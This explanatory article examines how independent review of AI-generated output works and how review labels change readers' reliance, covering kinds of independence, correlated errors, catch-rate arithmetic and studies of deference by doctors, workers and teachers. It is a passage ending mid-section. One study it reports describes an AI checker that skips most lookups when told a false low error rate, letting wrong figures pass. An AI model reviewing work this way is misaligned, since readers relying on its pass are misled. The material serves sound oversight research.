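# Independent review of AI-generated output and how it changes readers' reliance

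## What is a review of an AI output, and what makes a reviewer independent?

In an independent review of an AI output, a person or AI model other than the author checks something an AI system has produced, such as a report, a program or a medical note, before anyone relies on it. The reader is whoever uses the output afterwards. The practice is older than AI. Journals, software projects and crime laboratories have long had people check other people's work, and much of the evidence on reviewing comes from them.

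Suppose a consultancy has an AI system draft a report for a retail company that is considering opening a warehouse in a new region. The draft recommends the warehouse, mainly on the basis that demand in the region is growing by 12% a year. The true figure is 2%, but the AI took its number from an incorrect entry in an industry database. An analyst at the consultancy reviews the draft, and then a manager at the retail company reads the report and decides whether to sign a ten-year lease.

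The analyst's review can affect the manager in two ways. First, it can change the report. If the analyst checks the 12% against delivery records and corrects it, the manager gets a better report, even without knowing about the review. Second, knowing about the review can change what the manager does. A line on the cover such as "reviewed by a senior analyst" is a review label, a statement to the reader that someone has reviewed the output. A manager who sees it may skip the appendix or sign a week sooner, whether the analyst spent two days on the review or two minutes, because the label is the same in both cases.

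Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, make nearly the same distinction for organisations that offer chatbots to the public. They put human review before release among the measures that improve the information itself, and disclaimers and labels among those that shape the user's response to it. A review that the reader knows about belongs in both groups, so its two effects are easy to confuse. If managers make better decisions with reviewed reports, only a study that varies either the corrections or the label, and holds the other fixed, can show which one caused the improvement.

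### Independent of what?

Describing a reviewer as "independent" is incomplete without saying what the reviewer is independent of. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write clinical notes, one physician had made all the earlier human checks. That physician was also an author of the study, had designed the instrument under test and had written the grading rubric. The authors therefore gave 16 fresh items to a clinician who had no part in the work. They stated that "independent" meant independent of the study, and made no claim about how they had found the clinician.

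To be independent, a reviewer of AI output needs to avoid being swayed by the author's answer, being prone to the same mistakes, and sharing the author's interests. A reviewer can fail any one of these conditions and still meet the other two.

A reviewer has information independence when the author's answer has not influenced them. The analyst loses it on the first page of the draft, on reading that demand is growing "12% a year". The analyst then checks only whether 12% sounds right, instead of asking how fast demand is growing. The figure does sound right, because the draft surrounds it with a chart and several paragraphs about new housing.

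Researchers have measured this effect directly in crime laboratories. When a firearms examiner decides whether two bullets came from the same gun, a second examiner commonly verifies the decision. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a field study, found that the odds of the two disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times larger when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, point out that these were real cases in which nobody knew the true answer, so the result cannot show that the blind examiners were right more often. It does suggest that much of the agreement in ordinary verification occurs because the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright consider such verification worse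 than ineffective where it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion separately.

Hiding the draft is not always enough, either. *Biased and Biasing* describes how a mistaken briefing spreads when police tell a crime-scene investigator that a suicide was a homicide and the pathologist hears the same story before the autopsy. An email telling the analyst that the client loves the region and the draft looks promising could similarly bias the analyst before they open the draft.

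Suppose the analyst gets all this right and works out the growth rate before reading the report, but uses the same industry database, finds the same bad entry and gets 12%. Asking the same AI model could easily produce the same error. The analyst lacks error independence, which is freedom from the author's mistakes. The agreement looks like confirmation, but it gives the manager almost no evidence that the figure is right. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with chatbots, notes that when one AI process both produces an output and evaluates it, the evaluation may repeat the faulty reasoning.

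Correlated errors are mistakes that an author and a reviewer, or two reviewers, make on the same items more often than chance would predict. People can make them even without sharing a database. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners missed a true match in 8.8% of the relevant comparisons. The researchers estimated that an independent second examiner would have disagreed with 81% of those misses and repeated the other 19%. The 81% is a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags. If misses fell at random, a second examiner would repeat about 9% of them, so 19% looks like a modest correlation between the errors of people who never saw each other's answers.

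Suppose the analyst does find the 2%. The consultancy gets its fee when the client accepts the report, and the analyst's employer wants this one approved, so the finding ends up in a footnote as "growth may moderate". The analyst saw the error but lacked interest independence, which affected how the error was reported. A review at the research organisation RAND addressed this risk for *AI Security Priorities* (2026), whose authors had disclosed conflicts of interest. The reviewers had no financial interest in any organisation that the recommendations could affect. They received the authors' disclosure statement beforehand and had to judge whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted parties. They also saw the authors' conclusions, as peer reviewers normally do, so they were independent in interest but not in information.

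Engineers long ago divided independence in a similar way for software whose failure can kill people. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation) follows the professional body IEEE in listing technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) explains what each requires. Technical independence covers most of information and error independence. The checkers form their own understanding of the problem without influence from the developers, and they use their own tools or run extra tests on shared ones, in case a common tool masks an error. Managerial and financial independence guard mainly against conflicts of interest, by putting the budget and the choice of what to examine outside the developer's organisation. The choice of what to examine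 matters because an analyst whose boss assigns only the tables in the appendix would never see the 12%, however careful the analyst is.

For AI reviewers, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, makes finer distinctions. Context independence means that the reviewing model has no access to the conversation that produced the work. Temporal independence means that it has no memory of earlier review rounds, and structural independence means that it has no subordinate role that would invite flattery. Model independence means that the reviewer is a different model, typically from a different developer. Song adds that a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors, so error independence has to be measured.

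### Outsiders and insiders

A reviewer can be external without being fully independent. Suppose the manager grows nervous and hires a second consultancy to check the report. Its reviewer has no stake in the first firm's fee, and so has interest independence. But the reviewer reads the draft first and then checks its numbers against the industry database that everyone in the trade uses, and so has neither of the other kinds of independence.

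A colleague of the analyst at the original consultancy could work out a growth rate from only the question and the raw delivery records before opening the draft. The colleague would still arrive at 2%, even though their salary depends on the same fees.

*Blind testing in firearms* describes a somewhat similar procedure that one forensic laboratory's firearms section began in November 2015, in which managers pick one case a month and hide the first examiner's conclusions from the second. In eight of the 40 blind verifications reported in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss them. A disagreement doesn't prove that there was an error, but it might well not have occurred if the second examiner had seen the first's conclusions. The laboratory ran these checks without hiring anyone from outside.

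The National Research Council accepts that a checking team inside the developer's own company keeps some independence if it reports to different managers, but warns about peer pressure and about omissions that go unnoticed because the teams share a culture. More separation also has drawbacks. Air Force representatives told the council's committee that the further a checking team is from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings take to reach the developers. Outsiders also need time to learn the system.

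### Editing, proofreading and signing off

A reviewer judges whether the output is right and gives a verdict. Editing is a different activity, even when the same person does both, because an editor can rewrite every paragraph without checking whether the figures are right. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found some evidence of this difference in a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with double-checking answers (.21) and more strongly with having the chatbot rework them (.48).

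A proofreader compares a text with the rules of spelling and layout, and would close up the gap in "12 %" without wondering about the number. A sign-off without examination is a signature and nothing else. It may decide who takes the blame, but its catch rate is zero. On the cover of the report all of these can turn into the same phrase, "checked and approved", and the manager has no way to tell them apart. (European law, which in some cases lets human review stand in for an AI label, has its own test of what counts.)

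### Reliance, and two ways to misjudge

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is an action. A manager who signs a lease because the report recommends it is relying on the report. Overreliance means acting on an output that is wrong, as when the manager signs because of the incorrect 12% figure, and underreliance means rejecting an output that is sound.

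Trust calibration is the match between how much a reader relies on outputs and how often they are right. A manager who acts on every report from a source that is right half the time is badly calibrated. Good calibration on average is still a fairly weak standard. A manager who acts on 80 of every 100 reports from a source that is right 80% of the time meets it, even if the manager picks those reports at random and so, on average, acts on 16 wrong reports and discards 16 right ones. This is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, stress the stricter standard of being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

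Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and underweight evidence against it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the healthy engine. Although their instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots shut that engine down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the analyst never opens the delivery records, although they are a click away. In the strong form, the analyst opens them and sees 2%, but still approves the system's figure of 12% on the assumption that the system is more likely to be right.

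Deference is accepting the AI's answer without forming a judgement of one's own, whatever the reason. An analyst who has ten minutes to read eighty pages will defer. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias, because the analyst could not have found the contrary evidence with reasonable effort.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which firearms examiners focused on the few marks that matched on two cartridge cases and overlooked differences in shape that showed the two were fired from different guns. The belief need not come from a machine, and it can bias a reviewer against a machine's output. An analyst convinced that the region is dying, for example, would look for faults even in a correct draft.

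### Why a trust rating is weak evidence of reliance

The simplest way to study readers is to ask them how far they trust the output, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. One reason is that reliance depends on more than trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) lists workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task as other factors. A manager with a board meeting in an hour may use a report without believing much of it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment software especially reliable for predicting behaviour, yet preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026) complained of hallucinations and weak mathematics in AI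 systems but still relied on them heavily.

Trust and reliance can move by very different amounts. In *Why not both* (2023), on the trials where participants switched their answer after seeing the model's, trust scores were 5.5% higher and reliance scores 33% higher. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence had a modest positive link with reliance. But in every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants reversed an approval after talking to the AI, and the researchers found no evidence that the AI's warmth or personalisation affected reliance through trust. The timing of the trust measurement may also matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that a general disposition to trust had failed to predict reliance in earlier work, and proposes that trust reported just before a decision will predict it better.

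Self-reports of checking are hardly more reliable than self-reports of trust. In Pyae's survey, 67% of respondents agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it, and their answers had no detectable correlation with how much they trusted the chatbot (r = .01). In *Vibe Visualizing*, observers watched 60 sessions and counted three attempts to verify data. The studies involved different people and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much anyone exaggerates, but it is wide enough to make self-reported checking suspect.

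Researchers increasingly measure reliance by watching what people do. The most direct test is to plant an error and count who accepts it. Liu and colleagues put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers while 77 people used it to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip, then checked the finished work for the misinformation. They also logged clicks, scrolling, copying and pauses. People who relied too much on the chatbot pasted whole passages and didn't read the task first. Some hesitated over a false answer and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted it anyway.

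In another common design, participants decide alone, see the AI's answer, and decide again. Researchers then count how often participants who were wrong at first switch to a correct AI answer, and how often those who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong. Without the first decision, researchers couldn't tell whether participants followed the AI or already agreed with it. A manager who already believed in the region, for example, would have signed the lease even without a report.

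A reader can check an output before making a decision, and researchers can observe that checking by recording whether the reader opens the sources, how many, and for how long. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification, because a reader can open the right table, spend five minutes on it and still miss the error. Few of the studies they reviewed directly measure the steps before reliance. Another reason to be careful in applying this research to the manager is that in 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their own expertise.

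## How far should a review change what a reader believes?

Suppose the consultancy's AI drafts 1,000 reports, and 100 of them contain an error that would mislead the client. An analyst reviews them all and flags 80 of the wrong reports and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The other 875 reports pass, and 20 of them are wrong. A manager who receives a report that passed therefore faces a 2.3% chance of such an error, compared with 10% for an unreviewed report.

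Call the error rate before review e, the catch rate s, and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags) f. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is wrong once it has passed:

P(wrong | passed) = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, and the denominator is everything that passed. In the example, the error rate e is 10%, the catch rate s is 80% and the false-alarm rate f is 5%. The catch rate matters far more here than the false-alarm rate. Doubling f to 10% raises the chance that a passed report is wrong only from 2.3% to 2.4%, while cutting s to 60% nearly doubles it, to 4.5%. False alarms mainly affect how strongly a flag indicates an error. Of the 125 flagged reports, 80 are wrong, so a flag raises the chance of error from 10% to 64%, which is well short of proof.

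Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, expresses the same calculation as odds. Before the review, the odds that a report is sound are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies them by (1 − f)/(1 − s), which is 4.75 here, giving about 43 to 1. The multiplier depends on the reviewer and the starting odds depend on the author, so a reader needs to know something about both. If the same analyst reviewed drafts from a system that was wrong half the time, 17% of the passed reports would still be wrong.

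A catch rate also depends on how much there is to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a reviewer who has time to check five claims, picks them at random and never misjudges one. If two of a text's 10 claims are false, the reviewer has a 78% chance of finding at least one of them. If two of 80 are false, the chance is 12%. For a reader who starts at even odds that the text is sound, a pass raises the probability to 82% for the short text but only 53% for the long one. To keep it at 80% or more, the reviewer has to check 5 of the 10 claims but 40 of the 80. Padding a report with true statements therefore makes an error more likely to get through. The paper's experiments on claims with known labels closely matched its formula, as expected, because the labels acted as a perfect checker. Real reviewers can do better than random by going straight to the claims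 that matter, but the manager still can't learn much about an eighty-page report from a catch rate measured on two-page summaries.

### When the reviewer does not look

So far the analyst has examined every report. Suppose instead that the analyst defers to the AI with probability d, and passes the report unexamined. Nobody flags a report without looking at it, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both shrink by a factor of (1 − d):

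P(wrong | passed) = e[1 − s(1 − d)] / {e[1 − s(1 − d)] + (1 − e)[1 − f(1 − d)]}

If d is 0.5, the effective catch rate falls to 40% and the chance of error after a pass is 6.4%. If d is 1, the chance of error stays at 10%, as it was before the review. Aksu's multiplier is then 1, and the manager has learned nothing from the pass, even though the cover carries the same label as in the other cases.

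A client who judged the analyst by the quality of the flags wouldn't notice the problem either. The analyst only flags a report after examining it, so 64% of flagged reports are wrong for any d below 1. The number of flags does drop, from 125 per thousand reports to about 63, but the client could easily attribute that to better drafts.

The formula also assumes that the analyst is as likely to defer on a wrong report as on a correct one. An analyst who deferred only on routine reports with few errors would do less damage than one would expect from d, and one who deferred on the longest and most technical reports would probably do more. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reviewers defer.

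### Adding a second reviewer

If a second analyst with the same catch and false-alarm rates examines every report the first one passed, and their misses are independent, the second analyst catches 16 of the 20 remaining errors. That leaves four wrong reports among about 816, or 0.5%. Each independent review that a report passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by 4.75, so a few mediocre reviewers could in principle be worth more than one very good one.

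But suppose the second analyst consults the same industry database and misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed. Then 16 wrong reports survive and the chance of error is 1.9%, hardly better than the 2.3% after one review. The second review multiplies the odds that a report is correct by only 1.19. The second analyst catches four wrong reports and raises about 43 false alarms.

Testing the second analyst alone would not reveal this. Someone who misses 16 of those 20 errors, but only 4 of the 80 that the first analyst caught, still catches 80% overall. The important measure is how much the two analysts' misses overlap. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) writes the chance that both fail as the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the failures coincide. If the misses were independent, both analysts would miss the same 4% of the errors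 (20% of 20%). Here they both miss 16%, four times as many.

Ghanem applies this arithmetic to an author and a reviewer and proposes a "coincident-failure ratio", which is the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own mistakes divided by the miss rate on mistakes that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Ghanem expects the ratio to generally exceed 1 because some cases are hard for everyone, although deliberately different methods can push it below 1. The ratio matters for anyone who measures a catch rate by planting errors. If an analyst catches 80% of planted errors but has a ratio of 2, they miss 40% of the AI's own errors, and the chance of error after a pass is 4.5% instead of 2.3%. When the author and the reviewer are both AI models, researchers have to measure the ratio for each pair.

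### When the reader should check

The manager can also check the report, for instance by asking the warehouse team for the delivery records. That takes time, and it is worth doing when

(chance of error) × (reader's own catch rate) × (loss from acting on an error) > cost of checking

Suppose a check costs the manager 40 and catches 90% of errors, and acting on an error costs 1,000 in the same currency. The manager should then check any report whose chance of being wrong is above 40 / (0.9 × 1,000), or 4.4%. An unreviewed report (10%) needs checking, and so does one reviewed by an analyst who defers half the time (6.4%), but the manager should rely on a carefully reviewed report (2.3%). Checking becomes worthwhile once the analyst defers more than about a quarter of the time (d ≈ 0.25).

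Bańka and Chudziak give a different threshold for readers who cannot check an output and can only accept or reject it. These readers should accept an output that passed review only if the probability that it is sound is at least L/(V + L), where L is the loss from accepting a bad output and V is the gain from accepting a good one. If a bad lease costs four times what a good one earns, the manager needs to be at least 80% sure that a lease is sound to accept it.

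In practice, a reader can choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this choice by assuming that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent checking. Below some threshold error rate, it is again best not to check. Above it, the reader should check worse drafts for longer, stopping when the rate of undetected errors has fallen to the threshold. Better drafts therefore save the reader time, but they don't reduce the number of errors the reader acts on until they are good enough to use unchecked.

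The result also depends on whose loss goes into the rule. If a bad lease costs the company 1,000 but costs the manager personally only 100, the manager's threshold is 44%, and it isn't worth the manager checking even an unreviewed report. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker decides how hard to verify AI output, and the employer bears consequences that the worker doesn't fully share. The worker can rationally check too little even without automation bias. Behaviour also changes abruptly at the thresholds, so two workers with almost the same skill at checking can end up with quite different routines.

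Putting real numbers into such models is hard. Huang and colleagues give an example using one clinician who read 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15. From this they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors, far below the 90% assumed for the manager. But the estimate depends on a single case, the difference between 14 and 15.

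The manager could instead have someone audit a sample of passed reports. By a standard rule that Lijo uses, the auditor would have to check about 67 reports and find none wrong before the manager could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.4% are wrong. This is hard to achieve, because even if the review is careful and the true error rate is 2.3%, all 67 reports will be correct only about one time in five.

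### How a review can leave the reader worse off

A manager who gets no review checks everything, catches 90 of the 100 errors and acts on the other 10, or 1% of cases. Now suppose that the manager sees the review label, believes that the analyst examined every report, and stops checking. If the analyst really deferred half the time, 60 wrong reports get through, and the manager acts on errors in 6% of cases. (That is 60 of all 1,000 drafts, which is the same thing as 6.4% of those that passed.)

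| Per 1,000 drafts | What the manager does | Wrong reports acted on | Cost of checking | Checking plus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Checks every report | 10 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Careful review | Does not check | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Analyst defers half the time, manager doesn't know | Does not check | 60 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Analyst defers half the time, manager knows | Checks every passed report | 6 | 37,500 | 43,500 |

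A manager can act on more errors and still be better off. With a careful review, the manager acts on twice as many errors as with no review but saves 40,000 in checking, which more than covers the extra losses. Once d exceeds 37.5%, the extra losses outweigh the saving. Even the half-hearted review reduces the errors in the reports from 100 to 60. All the harm comes from the manager's mistaken belief about that review, and a manager who knew the real d would be better off with it than with no review.

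Lijo tested a similar situation by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check financial briefs containing nine figures against company filings. Under the instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each uncaught error wasted 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. When told the true error rate, the model mostly followed this arithmetic. At 2% it checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line.

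Lijo then planted errors in 30% of the briefs and told the model that the rate was 3%. The model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to uncaught errors. Telling the model to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped, and errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs. The model corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked up such a line.

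This is good evidence that a false belief about quality can cause the harm that the arithmetic predicts, at least in a checker whose costs are stated explicitly. Lijo acknowledges that it is not evidence about people, and a tenfold understatement is much larger than the gap between 6.4% and 2.3%. How a label changes what readers believe is particularly uncertain because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, researchers often infer a change in scepticism from a change in reliance.

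The warehouse numbers also depend on several assumptions:

- The manager knows the AI's error rate and the analyst's skill, and is wrong only about deference.
- Someone corrects every wrong report that the analyst flags, at no cost to the manager.
- The manager never rejects a sound report after checking it.
- The manager's misses are independent of the analyst's, so the manager catches 90% of the errors that survive the review, just as with fresh ones.

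The weakest assumption is probably that the analyst and the manager miss errors independently. Errors that survive a review are often hard to see, and the manager may use the same industry database as the analyst. If the manager catches only 45% of these errors, the threshold for checking rises to 8.9%. The half-examined reports are then no longer worth checking, although just as many of them are wrong.

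### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

Researchers call reliance appropriate when a person relies on AI output as much as it deserves. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that the literature doesn't define the term well. A common definition is that people should agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. By that standard, a manager who sensibly relies on carefully reviewed reports still fails in the 2.3% of cases where the reports are wrong, so an imperfect score doesn't always reflect bad judgement.

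A better score doesn't always reflect better judgement either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers therefore caution against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

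*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) reports two rates instead of a single score, using experiments in which people decide before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

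In one study, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of the AI advice they saw was wrong. Without explanations, they switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases where they had first been wrong and the AI was right (relative AI reliance). They kept their own answer in 71.9% of cases where they had first been right and the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). Mostly sticking to their first answer protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject much of the good advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance did not change detectably.

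These measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, so they miss the correlated errors that make reviews misleading. For example, a manager might already believe, wrongly, that demand is growing by 12%, read the same figure in the report and sign the lease. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis classify, 10 use the traditional approach, which counts this as overreliance, and another 10 use Schemmer's approach, which doesn't count it at all. The remaining two consider whether the AI's influence helps or harms the decision, and by that standard the case is "detrimental reliance".

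Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses following the AI too often or too rarely with following it in the wrong cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is the one an ideal decision-maker would choose with the same information. Over-reliance means exceeding that level, so acting on a particular wrong answer does not by itself count as over-reliance.

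Suppose the manager and the AI disagree about 100 warehouses, with the AI right about 60 and the manager about 40. Always following the AI gives 60 correct decisions, which is the baseline because it is the best result available without looking at individual cases. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker could use the details of each case to get 80 right, following the AI in 60 cases. A manager who always follows the AI gets 20 fewer right than the ideal, a shortfall that Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. A manager who follows the AI in 60 cases picked at random relies on it as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but gets only 52 right on average. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall of 28 discrimination loss. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the ideal, which is 20 here.

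The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations had not measurably improved their performance, and the original researchers suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal from the experiment's own data, which tends to overstate what anyone could achieve, but a more conservative estimate led to the same conclusion.

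For the same reason, if the consultancy prints a review label on every report that passes, the label cannot help the manager pick out the 20 wrong reports among the 875 that carry it. It may still bring the manager's overall reliance closer to the right level.

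## Do people who review AI output defer to it?

Many reviewers defer to AI output at least some of the time, but the rate varies a lot between experiments. In several studies, people made the opposite mistake and rejected correct AI advice.

Researchers can observe missed errors but not d, the probability that a reviewer passes an output without examining it. An analyst can miss the 12% without deferring to anyone, for instance by misreading the delivery records. To measure deference more closely, an experimenter can plant an error that anybody who looked would see, or show two groups the same error and tell only one that it came from an AI. Several of the studies below use neither method, so their miss rates mix deference with ordinary failure to spot a problem.

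### Doctors reviewing drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, which some doctors already review as part of their work. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit every draft before "sending" it, and the researchers then checked whether the errors remained.

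On average, a doctor let through two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Each one got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. An analyst who caught one-third of faulty warehouse reports would lower the chance that a passed report is wrong from 10% to only about 7%.

The reason the doctors missed so much is harder to determine. All 18 drafts came from an AI, so the study can't show whether the doctors would have read a colleague's drafts more carefully. Some errors in AI drafts are harmful omissions. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, explains that these may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Only four drafts were faulty, so a different choice of errors could have changed the catch rate considerably.

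### Accepting or flagging a figure

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) tested several possible causes of deference on 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table gave the emissions for one year and one category, "according to the AI", and the worker had to accept it or flag it as incorrect. The researchers had written these figures by hand to control the errors. Everyone first saw the same three tables, which didn't count towards the results, and then seven more in random order, four of them with a wrong figure.

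Workers caught some types of error far more often than others. Beck and colleagues report that workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules, although every screen included a summary of them.

Results from another table suggest that the low catch rate for rule errors came mostly from confusion rather than deference. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but to see this a worker had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers handled that table correctly. Most rejected the correct figure, which they would have accepted if they deferred to the AI whenever they were confused.

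The researchers also varied the effort involved by requiring half the workers to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. These workers flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as an example of a preference for mental shortcuts leading to automation bias. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher than the other workers' in the raw data (68% against 66%) and no different once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

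One would expect this if the extra typing made workers examine fewer figures. Accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, but for a reader who relies on a pass, such as the warehouse manager, a missed error is far worse. The extra typing would therefore make the review worse for the manager.

Two other changes had no clear effect. In one, the first three AI figures were either all right or all wrong, which made no meaningful difference to how workers judged the next seven. Workers may have arrived with settled opinions about AI or judged each table afresh, or three tables may have been too few to influence them. In the other, half the workers were offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, but Beck and colleagues also suspect that people were already trying, in which case a bonus would not have helped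 those who didn't know the accounting rules.

The workers' attitude to AI did predict their performance. The researchers had measured this attitude a week earlier for 1,230 of the workers. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The association held after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But researchers can't randomly assign attitudes to AI, so sceptics may differ in some other way that makes them better checkers.

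The experiment had no group that read the tables without an AI figure, so it can't show how many of the errors people missed are ones they would have made on their own.

### The same mistake from a colleague and from an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of labelling a mark as AI-generated. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the work deserved 8; in the lenient version, one was correct and it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

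Anyone who counted the correct answers could see that the mark of 5 was wrong, so this is a better test of deference than the emissions tables. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Mark under review | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
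| 5 for work worth 8 (too harsh) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 for work worth 2 (too lenient) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, though that estimate is imprecise and doesn't on its own rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But an analysis of harsh and lenient marks together found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

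But the AI label explains only a small part of the error. Teachers were still 1.4 points off when the overly harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, and they were further off when the mark was too lenient, whether it was attributed to a colleague or to AI. Most of the error comes from people staying close to a number they have already been shown, as the analyst did with the draft's 12%.

To explain why teachers defer to an AI only when it is strict, Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes the AI seem competent. In their statistical analysis, they attribute over half of the effect to perceived ability and responsibility. This explanation is fairly weak. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the ratings may partly justify what they had already done. They also rated the AI as less able than a human grader in both versions, though the difference was smaller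 in the harsh version.

Megalokonomou described this mismatch in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, and concluded that teachers' "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This is compatible with Beck's finding that sceptics catch more errors, because Beck compared sceptics with enthusiasts, whereas Megalokonomou compared what teachers as a group think of AI with what they do. Teachers could distrust AI on average and still defer to it, even if the most distrustful defer least.

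The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain because some of the estimates overlap, but they give some reason to doubt that people who are comfortable with AI will be the best at supervising it.

### Does research protect a reviewer?

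An obvious response is to give reviewers more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) did this in *Confirmation Bias*, a study of scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language.

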